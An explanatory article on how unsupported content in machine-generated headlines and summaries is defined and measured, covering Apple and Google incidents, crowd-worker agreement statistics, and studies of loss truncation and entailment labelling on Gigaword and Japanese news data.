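# Unsupported content in generated headlines and summaries, and how crowd workers judge it

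## What it means for an article to support a headline

Programs that write headlines and summaries in their own words sometimes add information that the article does not contain. Researchers call this unsupported content, or hallucination. They usually measure it by showing people the article and the output together and asking whether the article contains all the information in the output. Many of these people are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually without special training.

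Apple Intelligence, the AI software on recent iPhones, condenses a user's missed alerts into a single message. In January 2025, it summarized a BBC story about the darts player Luke Littler winning a semi-final at the PDC World Championship as "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler had not yet played the final, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. The rest of the message, about South Korea and rising flu cases, was accurate. The previous month, the same feature had put "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" under the BBC's name. Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC complained to Apple.

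Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps later in January, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. It restored them in iOS 26 later that year with a red warning, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quoted: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." According to 9to5Mac, the underlying models also seemed to have improved, though Apple had explained little about what it changed.

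In January 2026, Google's Discover news feed showed the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a PCMag article that reported the opposite, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026). In a statement printed in Hollister's *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* (2026), Google said that such headlines draw on a range of sites and do not rewrite any one article's headline. If so, a reader who checks the headline against PCMag's story is using only part of the relevant text. Part of the relevant text is also missing in the Apple cases. Apple's software was shortening the BBC's own alerts, and heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence* noted that it was unclear how the Mangione alert was originally worded. Without that wording, nobody can tell exactly how the error arose. Researchers avoid this problem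 by choosing one text in advance, called the source text, and judging the output against it alone.

### Writing headlines by machine

An extractive summariser copies sentences from the source. It can mislead by leaving things out, but there is little opportunity for it to add unsupported content. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, so it can join a name to the wrong verb or add a detail that isn't in the source. Headline generation almost always has to be abstractive, because a headline is much shorter than the article's sentences.

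Much of the early research used one dataset drawn from the Gigaword archive of news text. According to *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017), it contains about 3.8 million training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, each made of the first sentence of a news article and the headline published with it. The program learns to produce the headline, which averages eight words, from the sentence, which averages 31. Researchers then score the program's output against the published headline, known as the reference headline. A script prepares the text by converting it to lower case, replacing every digit with a hash sign, and replacing words that occur fewer than five times with a placeholder for "unknown".

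This preparation makes support harder to judge. If a program changed 1,200 refugees to 4,500, both numbers would appear as the same row of hash signs, and the error would be invisible. Rare words are often names, and a judge cannot check a name that has been replaced by a placeholder. The pairs themselves are also mismatched, because an editor who writes a headline has the whole article and the program gets only one sentence. Cao and colleagues print a reference headline, for a story about the space shuttle Atlantis leaving the Mir station, that ends with "by emmanuel" and a placeholder. This is presumably the reporter's byline, attached to the headline by accident, and it does not appear in the source sentence. Training on pairs like this one teaches a program to add details it cannot get from its input.

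The standard automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a generated headline shares with the reference headline. It does not compare the headline with the source text. A headline can therefore score well even if it gets wrong who did what, and a headline that the source fully supports can score zero because it uses different words.

### Support as entailment

Researchers took their definition of support from work on entailment. A text entails a statement if a reader can infer from the text that the statement is true. This standard is looser than logical proof because readers may also use ordinary knowledge of language and the world. A text can entail a statement, contradict it, or do neither.

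Suppose the whole source text is "Littler won the semi-final on Thursday and plays the final on Friday." This entails that Littler played on Thursday and contradicts the statement that he lost on Thursday. It neither entails nor contradicts the statement that the semi-final was sold out. Apple's alert said that Littler had won the championship, which the text contradicts because the final is still to come. If the source text ended at "Thursday", it would neither entail nor contradict the alert, because it would not mention that the final was still to come. The label therefore depends on where the source text ends, which matters a good deal for studies that show workers only an article's first sentence.

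In an ordinary inference exercise, "neither" is a harmless answer and often the right one. The statement is there to test whether a person or program notices that the text leaves the matter open, and nobody takes it as news. But readers of a summary take every statement in it as a report of what the article contains. If the summary settles a matter that the article leaves open, they learn something the article never established. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, therefore define a consistent summary as one that contains only statements entailed by the source, so a summary fails if any statement in it contradicts the source or is neither entailed nor contradicted by it.

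A contradicting error, or intrinsic hallucination, misstates what is in the source. For example, one headline that Kryściński and colleagues collected used the name of an arrested mother for her quadriplegic son, who had been left in the woods. An unsupported addition, or extrinsic hallucination, is content that the source neither establishes nor contradicts. Such an addition may be true, so judging support is a narrower task than fact-checking.

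Additions of this kind are easy to overlook because they read naturally. *On-Device Foundational Biases*, by the organisation AI Forensics, tested Apple's summariser on texts that were deliberately ambiguous, for example about which person a pronoun referred to. In 77% of its summaries of 70,000 such texts about people at work, the summariser tied the pronoun to a particular profession, although the text had left this open. In another 900 texts, about social situations, it invented an association 15% of the time, compared with 6% for Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third of the size. The texts were built to provoke the error, so these percentages don't show how often it happens in everyday alerts.

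In 2019, programs trained on standard entailment datasets, which test whether one sentence follows from another, judged summaries poorly. Kryściński and colleagues used a classifier trained on a large dataset of this kind to sort summary sentences into consistent and inconsistent. It scored 51.5% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Their own classifier reached 74%. They trained it on sentences from news articles that they had altered by swapping names and numbers or inserting a "not". The first classifier did poorly partly because entailment datasets pair one short sentence with another, whereas a single claim in a summary may draw on several parts of a long article. Researchers have since largely moved on to LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to decide whether a source supports an output.

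### The all-or-nothing rule

Most headlines make more than one claim. Let *H* be a headline with claims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and let *S* be the source text. Write *s*ᵢ = 1 if *S* entails claim *c*ᵢ, and *s*ᵢ = 0 if *S* contradicts the claim or leaves it open. Then

support(*H*, *S*) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

The product is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a single unsupported claim makes the whole headline unsupported. The definition of consistency implies this all-or-nothing rule, though judges do not always apply it so strictly.

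The three headlines below are for this invented source sentence: "The port authority laid off 1,970 dockworkers on Monday after grain shipments fell by a third."

The headline "Port sheds jobs as grain trade shrinks" is supported because both of its claims follow from the source, even though the two share almost no words. A very strict judge might object that "as" suggests a cause where the source has only "after", but most news readers take "after" to suggest a cause too.

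"Port lays off 2,000 dockworkers" is harder to judge. Read literally, 2,000 is the wrong number, but most readers take a round figure in a headline as approximate, and the article supports that reading. "More than 2,000" would be unsupported on any reading. The formula takes each *s*ᵢ as given, so whoever writes the workers' instructions has to decide how much rounding to allow and distinguish rounding from changing the figure. Kryściński and colleagues, for example, marked it as an error when a program wrote "back in 1970" about the video game Space Invaders, which the article dated to the late 1970s.

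The headline "Port lays off 1,970 dockworkers after union talks fail" repeats the article's exact number and much of its wording, but it fails because the article contains nothing about talks with a union. The claim about layoffs scores 1 and the claim about failed talks scores 0, so the headline's score, which is their product, is 0.

Quotation marks add the claim that somebody used exactly these words, so a paraphrase that would be acceptable in a summary is wrong inside them. The New York Times made this mistake in 2026 when it published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. Tobitt (2026) lists the incident in *AI in journalism*.

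Under this rule, longer outputs are more likely to fail. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a headline with one claim passes 95% of the time and a summary with five claims passes only 77% of the time. Results also depend on what counts as one output. Apple's message about Littler joined three news items. It was unsupported when judged as a single output, but two-thirds right when judged item by item. Both counts are valid, so a percentage of unsupported outputs means little unless the reader knows which unit was used.

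### An early count

Cao and colleagues, who believed they were the first to study the problem in abstractive summarisation, picked 100 random sentences from the Gigaword test set and read the headlines that two programs had written for them. They marked each headline as faithful, fake or, if it was too broken to judge, unclear. One program was a recurrent neural network, a standard design at the time that writes a headline word by word. Of its 100 headlines, 68 were faithful, 27 fake and 5 unclear.

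The typical fake attached a verb to the wrong noun. One source sentence reported a delay to the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims after the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, pulled out of a scheme to take refugees home. The network wrote "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia", in which the people are postponed instead of their return, and the agency leaves the country instead of the scheme. The reference headline was "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed". The two headlines share four words, out of nine in the network's and five in the reference. ROUGE-1, the version of the score that counts single words, combines these proportions into 0.57, far above the 0.37 that the best program in the paper averaged over the whole test set. "Refugees' return delayed", which the source supports, would have scored zero because it shares no words with the reference.

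The authors built the other program themselves. It received the sentence and a list of short factual fragments that other software had extracted from it, to help the program match subjects with their verbs. It produced 6 fake headlines and 87 faithful ones.

A count of 27 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 36%. The authors did the marking themselves, including for their own program's output, and reported no measure of agreement between judges. The abstract rounds the 27 to "nearly 30%", and two years later Kryściński and colleagues cited the paper, along with three others, for the statement that up to 30% of summaries from abstractive models contain inconsistencies. The rounding is fair, but the original number describes one program, of a kind now long out of date, that worked from a single sentence.

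Newer figures exist, but for different tasks. One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, had no support in the sources they cited, according to an analysis reported by Petrova (2026) in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries aren't ...*. This 11% is not directly comparable with the 27% from Cao and colleagues, because they counted whole headlines and this analysis counted single claims. If an answer made five claims and each independently had a one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, only about 55% of answers would pass the all-or-nothing rule. A New York Times report cited by CJR found one in ten AI Overviews answers incorrect, but it counted false answers rather than unsupported ones.

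### Crowd workers, votes and agreement

Researchers can read 100 headlines themselves but not several thousand, so for larger samples they usually hire crowd workers. Each worker reads a source text and a generated headline or summary, answers a question about them, and earns a small fee per answer. This is cheap and fast, but workers may be careless or may understand the question differently from the researcher. Kryściński and colleagues tried to collect labels this way but gave up because the workers agreed with each other too little and the overall quality was too low. They labelled 1,434 summary sentences themselves instead.

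The common remedy for workers' mistakes is to give each item to several workers and keep the answer that most of them choose. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. But majority voting helps only when the typical worker is more likely to be right than wrong. If an error is so subtle that each worker has a 40% chance of noticing it, a majority of three will catch it 35% of the time, less often than one worker would.

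To find out whether workers are judging the same thing at all, researchers measure how often they agree. The plain percentage can flatter them. Suppose that two workers judge 100 headlines for unsupported content. Each flags 10, and 5 of the flagged headlines are the same. Both workers then pass 85 headlines, so they agree on 90 of the 100. But two people who flagged 10% of the headlines at random would also agree most of the time. They would both flag a headline in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases and both pass it in 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, which makes 82% agreement by luck alone. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the workers have actually covered:

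κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 0.44 is consistent with the flags, since each worker confirmed only half of the other's. If each worker had flagged 50 headlines and the two still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. The same raw agreement can therefore produce quite different kappas, and raw agreement is least informative when errors are rare. Kappa doesn't reveal errors that both workers overlook, because it counts those cases as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, by comparing observed disagreement with the disagreement chance would produce. It works with any number of judges, even when some haven't judged every item.

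## A graded rating of Gigaword headlines

Workers can also judge how much of a headline its source supports. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, showed crowd workers headlines from the Gigaword dataset and had them sort each one into a bucket, from "all information" to "no information", by how much of it the article contained. They were testing loss truncation, a new way of training headline generators. Their generator's headlines scored 3.79 on average, and the reference headlines, written by journalists, scored 3.63.

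The generator was a small recurrent network, broadly like the one Cao and colleagues had tested, and it had no information about the news that the journalists lacked. Its higher score came from how Kang and Hashimoto posed the question and from the kind of headline their method favours.

### From omissions to additions

Kang and Hashimoto adapted their question from *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017), which studied natural language generation (NLG) programs that turn a list of facts about a restaurant or hotel, called a meaning representation, into a sentence. Given a name, an area and a moderate price range, such a program might write "X is a moderately priced restaurant in X", where X stands in for the names. Three workers scored each of 2,460 sentences for informativeness on a six-point scale, answering the question "Does the utterance provide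 all the useful information from the meaning representation?"

This wording tests for omissions. "X is a restaurant in X" would lose points because it omits the price. "X is a moderately priced restaurant in X with a lovely garden" would get full marks on a literal reading, although the list doesn't include a garden.

Kang and Hashimoto reversed the question, asking whether the source contained all the information in the output. The sentence that omits the price now passes, and the one that adds the garden fails. They could hardly have kept the original question, since an eight-word headline has to leave out most of an article. But the reversed question is a different task, so the reliability that Novikova and colleagues measured doesn't apply to it. Novikova and colleagues' workers reached an intra-class correlation of 0.45, which the paper calls moderate agreement. (Like kappa, this measure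 is 1 when judges agree perfectly.) Their task was probably also easier, because checking a short list for gaps takes less work than searching a news text for support for everything a headline claims.

### What the workers did

Kang and Hashimoto sampled 312 examples and had two Mechanical Turk workers rate each one. The categories were "all information", "most information", "little information", "no information" and "invalid", which was for headlines that were completely off topic or were not news headlines. The instructions described "little" as very little, so no category clearly fit a half-supported headline.

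The survey mixed real headlines with generated ones and included control questions. Its instructions warned that the researchers would reject submissions that strayed too far from the "ground truth". This warning discourages random clicking, but it may also give careful workers a reason to be generous to any headline that looks professional, because they know that some headlines are real and that they could lose their fee. The paper doesn't report how many submissions the researchers rejected.

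The instructions call the source text a "news article", but workers probably saw only its first sentence, because the dataset contains nothing more and the paper's examples show a single sentence of context. Workers were also told not to penalise the dataset's hash signs and "unknown" markers, so the ratings do not count the errors that these hide.

Kang and Hashimoto do not report which number each bucket stood for or how often the two workers agreed. With only two workers per headline, no majority could settle a disagreement.

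### Loss truncation

A headline generator gives a probability to every word that could come next. In standard training, the program reads a source sentence *x* and compares its predictions with the reference headline *y*, word by word. Its loss on that headline is

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the words of the headline. A word with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a word with a probability close to zero adds a great deal. Training makes the total smaller, so the least predictable headlines pull hardest on the generator.

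Many of those headlines are unpredictable because they contain information that the source sentence lacks. In one of Kang and Hashimoto's examples, the sentence reports that Microsoft is unveiling its first new operating system for personal computers in five years. The reference headline adds that businesses can get the upgrade on Thursday, but nothing in the sentence indicates the day. A generator can reduce its loss on such headlines by making weekdays more probable in general, but it will then also put weekdays into headlines for other stories.

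To find out how common this was, Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 reference headlines by hand and found that 35% needed facts that were not in the source sentence. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the headlines that the sentence entailed. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this difference of 13.8 means that a typical headline with new facts had about a millionth of the probability of a typical entailed one. Above a loss of 40, more than 80% of the headlines needed new facts. Part of the gap may reflect length, because losses add up over more words in a longer headline. The paper doesn't compare the lengths of the two groups.

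Loss truncation uses the loss as a cheap sign that a headline is unsupported. It works as follows:

1. Train the generator on all the pairs in the standard way, for 100,000 updates. Losses carry little information at the start of training, and even an unsupported headline can teach the generator how headlines are worded.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the value that separates the highest fraction *c* from the rest. Kang and Hashimoto set *c* to 0.6, so 60% of examples lie above the cutoff.
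3. Train for another 100,000 updates, but ignore every example whose loss is above the cutoff. Update the cutoff along the way.
4. When the generator is finished, have it draw a batch of headlines for each source sentence. Keep the tenth of the batch with the lowest loss, and pick one of those at random.

The last step, rejection sampling, is optional and meant for users who want only high-probability headlines. For a sentence about bird flu, this step kept "Two reported positive for bird flu in Eastern Turkey" and discarded "Two officials fail to get good for bird flu in Eastern Turkey".

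Dropping 60% of the examples is drastic when only 35% are unsupported. Even if the cutoff removed every unsupported headline, it would also remove 25 of every 65 supported ones, or 38%. For the second half of its training, the generator is trained on the headlines that are easiest to predict from the source sentence.

Kang and Hashimoto also give a theoretical argument for truncation. They want headlines that even the best possible classifier could not tell apart from human ones. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far a generator is from this goal. It is 0 when the classifier can do no better than guess and 1 when it is always right. They prove that

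TV² ≤ ½ KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *p̂*) + 2*c* + *c*²

Here *p*ₜ is the distribution of the human headlines left after truncation, *p̂* is the generator's distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the average loss that training can remove. If *c* is small, a generator that fits the remaining headlines well therefore cannot be too easy to detect. At *c* = 0.6, the setting used for Gigaword, the last two terms alone add up to 1.56. TV² can never exceed 1, so the inequality is correct but guarantees nothing at this setting. The evidence for the method on Gigaword is empirical.

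### The scores

| How the headlines were produced | Mean score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation with rejection sampling | 3.79 | 0.06 |
| Journalists (reference headlines) | 3.63 | 0.05 |
| Standard training, beam search | 3.51 | 0.05 |
| Standard training, top-p sampling (p = 0.4) | 3.42 | 0.05 |
| Standard training, top-k sampling (k = 2) | 3.29 | 0.05 |
| Standard training, plain sampling | 2.96 | 0.05 |

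The bottom four rows differ only in how the generator turns its probabilities into a headline. Plain sampling picks each word at random in proportion to its probability. Top-k sampling picks from the *k* most probable words, and top-p sampling picks from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to *p*. Beam search extends several partial headlines at once and returns the most probable complete one it finds. Kang and Hashimoto chose *k* and *p* to make the output about as varied as their own method's.

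Moving from plain sampling to beam search raises the mean rating by 0.55, about twice the 0.28 that separates beam search from the top row. The survey used rejection sampling only with the truncated generator and did not include that generator without it, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from truncation. Rejection sampling also made the output much less varied. When Kang and Hashimoto added it, the truncated generator's score on a separate measure of diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.12, compared with 0.18 for beam search and 0.98 for plain sampling.

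"All information" more likely counted as 4 than as 5 in the missing number code. With "all information" at 4 and "most information" at 3, the mean would have been 3.65 if workers had put the 65% of reference headlines that are entailed in the top category and the other 35% in the next one. That is almost exactly the 3.63 that the journalists' headlines received. If "all information" had counted as 5, the average reference headline would have fallen below "most information", which is hard to reconcile with the hand classification.

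The paper reports a mean rating of 3.79 with a standard error of 0.06, but 312 ratings with that mean on a scale from 0 to 4 cannot have a standard error above about 0.05. Perhaps the 312 examples were divided among the six conditions, so that each mean is based on far fewer headlines.

### How a generator can outscore journalists

The journalists wrote their headlines for the whole article, but the workers probably judged them against one sentence. For example, one source sentence reports that Donna Shalala, US health secretary in the 1990s, is wearing a moustache to promote public health. The published headline is "Milk on Her Lip Shalala Raises Eyebrows". The article presumably goes on to explain the milk, but a worker who has only the sentence must mark the headline down. A generator that has only the sentence is unlikely to mention milk, so its headline avoids this penalty because it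 is based on less information.

Journalists also make real mistakes, or at least take liberties. Another source sentence describes Fidelity as a British investment fund that has raised its stake in the sportswear maker Puma. The reference headline calls it a "private equity firm", which the sentence does not establish. The truncated generator wrote "Fidelity increases stake in Puma", which is completely supported but omits the size of the stake. The question concerns only additions, so the omission does not lower the rating. Kang and Hashimoto explain the high score in much the same way, saying that their method steers the generator towards titles that are easy to predict and therefore likely to be accurate.

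The lead over the journalists is also statistically fragile. It is 3.79 − 3.63 = 0.16, and if the two means are independent, its standard error is

√(0.06² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.078

The lead is thus about 2.05 standard errors, just above the conventional threshold of 1.96. Because the paper rounds all four numbers to two decimals, the true ratio could be between about 1.8 and 2.4.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Two workers who rate the same headline will tend to agree, so the second rating adds less information than a rating of a new headline would. The paper doesn't explain how the standard errors were computed. If the calculation assumed independent ratings, but ratings of the same headline correlate at 0.5, the correct standard errors are 1.22 times the reported ones and the ratio drops to about 1.7. Each worker may also have rated many headlines, and a lenient worker who happened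 to get more of the generator's headlines would have raised the generator's mean rating.

The difference between the two means could also be more stable than the formula implies. If the same workers judged both kinds of headline for the same source sentences, lenient workers and easy sentences would raise both means without changing the difference much. A sentence-by-sentence comparison would settle this, but it requires the individual ratings. Kang and Hashimoto claim only that their generator matches the human level, which is a fair reading. The evidence that it beats beam search is much stronger, with a lead of about 3.6 standard errors.

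### What a mean rating leaves out

Consider two imaginary generators that each write 100 headlines, with ratings from 4 for "all information" to 1 for "no information":

| | All (4) | Most (3) | Little (2) | None (1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 79 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 3.79 |
| Generator B | 93 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3.79 |

A and B have the same mean rating, but under the all-or-nothing rule, 79% of A's headlines are supported and 93% of B's. An editor could reasonably prefer either, because B's seven failures are completely invented, while A's 21 may each contain only a weekday that the source doesn't support.

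At lower means the possible difference is larger. A generator with a mean of exactly 3 might have written only "most information" headlines, none of them fully supported. It might also have written two-thirds "all" and one-third "none", which would make 67% fully supported. For any mean *m* between 3 and 4 on this scale, the share *f* of headlines in the top bucket can lie anywhere in the range

*m* − 3 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − 1) / 3

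If Kang and Hashimoto used this scale, their generator's share was between 79% and 93%, the journalists' between 63% and 88%, and beam search's between 51% and 84%. In the hand classification, the journalists' share was about 65%, near the bottom of their range, so the generator probably did better than they did under the all-or-nothing rule too. Beam search has no similar check, so its share could have been higher than the generator's, even though its mean was clearly lower.

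The "most information" bucket also mixes harmless errors with serious ones. Apple's alert that Luke Littler had won the championship named the right player and tournament, and a worker who counts pieces of information might well decide that the BBC's story contained most of it. Novikova and colleagues warned that averages can mislead because they do not identify the worst cases. Each worker must also decide where "most" ends, which can make ratings less consistent.

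### Copying raises the score

A generator can avoid unsupported content by reusing the source's words. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much this helps. They divided the Gigaword training pairs into four groups by coverage, the percentage of a headline's words that also occur in the source. They then fine-tuned BART, a pretrained language model, separately on each group. For 200 articles, they asked three workers per headline whether the article supported it, yes or no.

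| Training data | Coverage of the output (%) | Judgements of "supported" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| All data, standard training | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| All data, loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 |

The support score rose by 17 points from the generator trained on the least copied quarter to the one trained on the most copied, although none of the four generators had any special protection against unsupported content. Ladhak and colleagues therefore use these four as a baseline, and count a method as a real improvement only if its output has more support than copying alone would give at the same coverage. Loss truncation fails this test because it reached 87.2% support, below the 87.8% that a straight line between the two most copied quarters gives at the same coverage.

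The objection is sound, but the results do not show that loss truncation worked by copying. It raised coverage by 3.4 points over standard training. On the same line, that much extra copying should add only about 0.6 points of support. Support actually rose by 3.8 points. Standard training had less support than its coverage predicted, and loss truncation made up most of the shortfall. But with 200 headlines per generator, each support score has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so both the gain and the remaining shortfall could be due to chance.

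Kang and Hashimoto do not report how much their headlines copied. Rejection sampling probably increased copying, since it keeps the most probable headlines and copied words are often the easiest to predict. But a high support score doesn't require heavy copying. When Ladhak and colleagues used the workers' own judgements to pick the best of the four generators' headlines for each article, support reached 98% at a coverage of only 64%. Using the same judgements to choose and score the headlines inflates the 98%, but the result still shows that the candidates usually included a well-supported headline that used new words.

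### Whether a high loss reveals an unsupported headline

Loss truncation can remove unsupported headlines only if their losses are clearly higher than those of supported ones. In the 300 headlines that Kang and Hashimoto classified, they were higher on average, but the two groups could still overlap a lot. In *Error Norm Truncation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) marked the exact words in the same headlines that the source sentence did not entail, then measured each word's loss with a larger version of BART. The losses of unsupported and supported words overlapped considerably.

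A word can have a low probability because many other words would fit equally well. Suppose the reference headline has "house" and the generator gives it a probability of 1%. If the other 99% is spread evenly over 99 reasonable alternatives, such as "building" and "mansion", nothing is wrong with "house". If the 99% goes to one other word, "house" is more suspicious. The loss is 4.6 in both cases. Li and colleagues instead measure the distance between the whole list of predicted probabilities and a list that has 1 for the actual word and 0 for the rest. That distance is about 1.0 when the alternatives share the probability and 1.4 when one alternative gets the full 99%. It separated unsupported words from supported ones better than the loss did, although some overlap remained.

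Another problem is that unsupported content is often only a few words long. Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, tried both whole-summary and single-word truncation on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. According to an automatic error detector, ignoring the half of the words with the highest loss reduced errors, but ignoring the half of the summaries with the highest loss did not. The researchers suggest that three or four wrong words in a 20-word summary barely change its average loss. Single-word truncation can still miss part of an error. In a summary that called a rugby player a "flanker", which the article did not, the method dropped "flank" but kept "er", because the ending is easy to predict after "flank".

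Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, retested loss truncation on Gigaword with BART. It slightly raised word overlap with the reference headlines, from 35.70 to 35.85 on a version of ROUGE, but they did not measure whether the articles supported the generated headlines. Length can also distort which examples loss truncation discards. When they used it to train a story generator, it discarded long stories because of their high losses, and the generator wrote stories that were too short.

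Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested whether noisy training examples have higher loss than clean ones, using five datasets of summaries and simplified texts. They called an example noisy if its reference text contained a name, number, date or similar item that was missing from the source. Before training, noisy and clean examples had nearly the same loss. After one pass through the data, noisy examples had a higher average loss on every dataset, but the difference was sometimes small (0.049 against 0.043 on XSum). No single loss cutoff could cleanly separate the noisy examples from the clean ones.

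They therefore tried a fine-grained version, which bases the cutoff only on the losses of names, numbers and similar items. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained at least one such item that the source didn't support.

| Dataset | Standard training | Loss truncation | Fine-grained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
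| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| XSum (BBC news) | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 |

Ordinary loss truncation helped on all five datasets despite its doubtful premise, but on the two news datasets most outputs still had an unsupported item. The fine-grained version did better than the ordinary one on Cochrane and ASSET and worse on the other three. On XSum, unsupported items even had a lower average loss than supported ones after training, the opposite of what the method assumes. Flores and Cohan got the best result on CNN/DailyMail by deleting every reference sentence that contained an unsupported item before training, which reduced the rate to 32.0%. All these rates come from an automatic count of names and numbers, which cannot detect a wrong verb or a reversed meaning.

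More recent work on large language models suggests that how useful the loss is as a warning sign depends on what the model already knows. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of fine-tuning such models on tasks other than headline writing. Giving less weight to improbable words consistently beat standard training when the model was already strong, but did worse when the model was weak, because an improbable word was then often something it still had to learn.

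## Yes-or-no votes on English and Japanese headlines

Loss truncation uses a training headline's unpredictability as a sign that it is unsupported. Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, instead asked people whether English and Japanese reference headlines were supported. They trained a classifier on the answers and used it to remove unsupported headlines from the training data.

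### The labelling guideline

Judges read a source text and a headline and chose one of three labels. "Entail" meant that the article covers all the facts in the headline. "Non-entail" meant that the headline conflicts with the article or mentions facts that the article cannot confirm. "Incomprehensible" was for pairs that nobody could judge, for instance because of garbled characters. If a headline was only shortened in the usual headline style, judges were to try "entail" or "non-entail" instead.

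The word "all" makes the task all-or-nothing, so unlike Kang and Hashimoto's workers, these workers didn't have to decide how much counts as "most information". The "non-entail" label covers both contradictions and unsupported additions, so the results don't show how common each is.

Another clause deals with wording that the article doesn't use. If the fact behind it "can be derived from the article", the pair still counts as entailed. Headlines nearly always rephrase, so the guideline needs some such clause, but it leaves each judge to decide how much inference to allow. The paper's examples give an idea of the limits:

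| Source text (shortened) | Headline | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|
| France hopes to secure a contract to supply submarines to the Malaysian navy | France keen to sell submarines to Malaysian navy | Yes |
| 69,700 local people to work | 70,000 employees | Yes |
| A British boxing promoter announces the signing of three world title contenders | Three foreign boxers join British stable | No |
| Lazio and Roma will be playing for more than local bragging rights | Football: Italian Serie A table | No |

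The second headline rounds a number and describes people who will work as employees, and both changes are acceptable. The third fails only because of the word "foreign", since the sentence doesn't indicate where the boxers come from. The examples also keep their digits, which Gigaword usually replaces with hash signs, so the judges could assess rounding.

### First sentence or full article

Matsumaru and colleagues had three people judge 1,000 pairs of source text and headline from the Gigaword test set and 1,000 from JAMUL, a collection of articles and headlines from the Japanese newspaper The Asahi Shimbun. A pair counted as entailed if at least two of the three chose that label. The researchers collected these judgments once with the opening of each article as the source text and once with the full article.

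| Dataset | Opening shown | Entailed by the opening (%) | Entailed by the full article (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | First sentence | 70.3 | 92.8 |
| JAMUL | First three sentences | 61.4 | 94.2 |

If the judges saw the same headlines both times, at least 225 of the 1,000 English headlines, or about three-quarters of the 297 first judged unsupported, were judged supported when the judges could see the rest of the article. In the Japanese set, at least 328 of 386 (85%) changed in the same way. Most headlines that fail under the standard Gigaword setup are therefore supported by the full article, and they fail because the journalist used information from later in the article.

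Three Japanese sentences support fewer headlines than one English sentence. A likely reason is that the Japanese headlines are longer. JAMUL headlines average about 15 words and Gigaword headlines 8 or 9, so a Japanese headline probably makes more claims that could be unsupported.

Sometimes the missing information isn't in the article at all. A Japanese version of the paper, *見出し生成の忠実性の改善* (松丸, 高瀬 and 岡崎, 2020), has an example about a general election in which the source text gives the polling day as the 14th. The generated headline put the vote "tomorrow", and the published one had "today". A reader can't tell which is right without knowing the newspaper's date. The published headline was true and the generated one false, but the source text supports neither.

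The source texts were kept this short for reasons that had little to do with measuring support. The researchers who built the Gigaword task in 2015 gave no reason for using only the first sentence, which contains on average 31 of an article's 478 words. Matsumaru and colleagues suspect that full articles took too long to train on, and that the first sentence already summarises the story well. The Japanese training set, JNC, has 1.8 million headlines, each paired with three sentences. The Asahi Shimbun's *JNC & JAMUL* explains that important information often comes at the start of an article, and that limiting the text kept the corpus affordable.

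Even with the full article, judges voted that 7.2% of the English headlines and 5.8% of the Japanese ones were not entailed. Some of these must be real mismatches, such as a headline that labels a league table. Others may be errors, since a judge can overlook the supporting sentence in an article of 478 words. A judge can also make the opposite error and assume that the article supports a headline without finding where. Matsumaru and colleagues report no measure of agreement, so it is unclear how common either error was.

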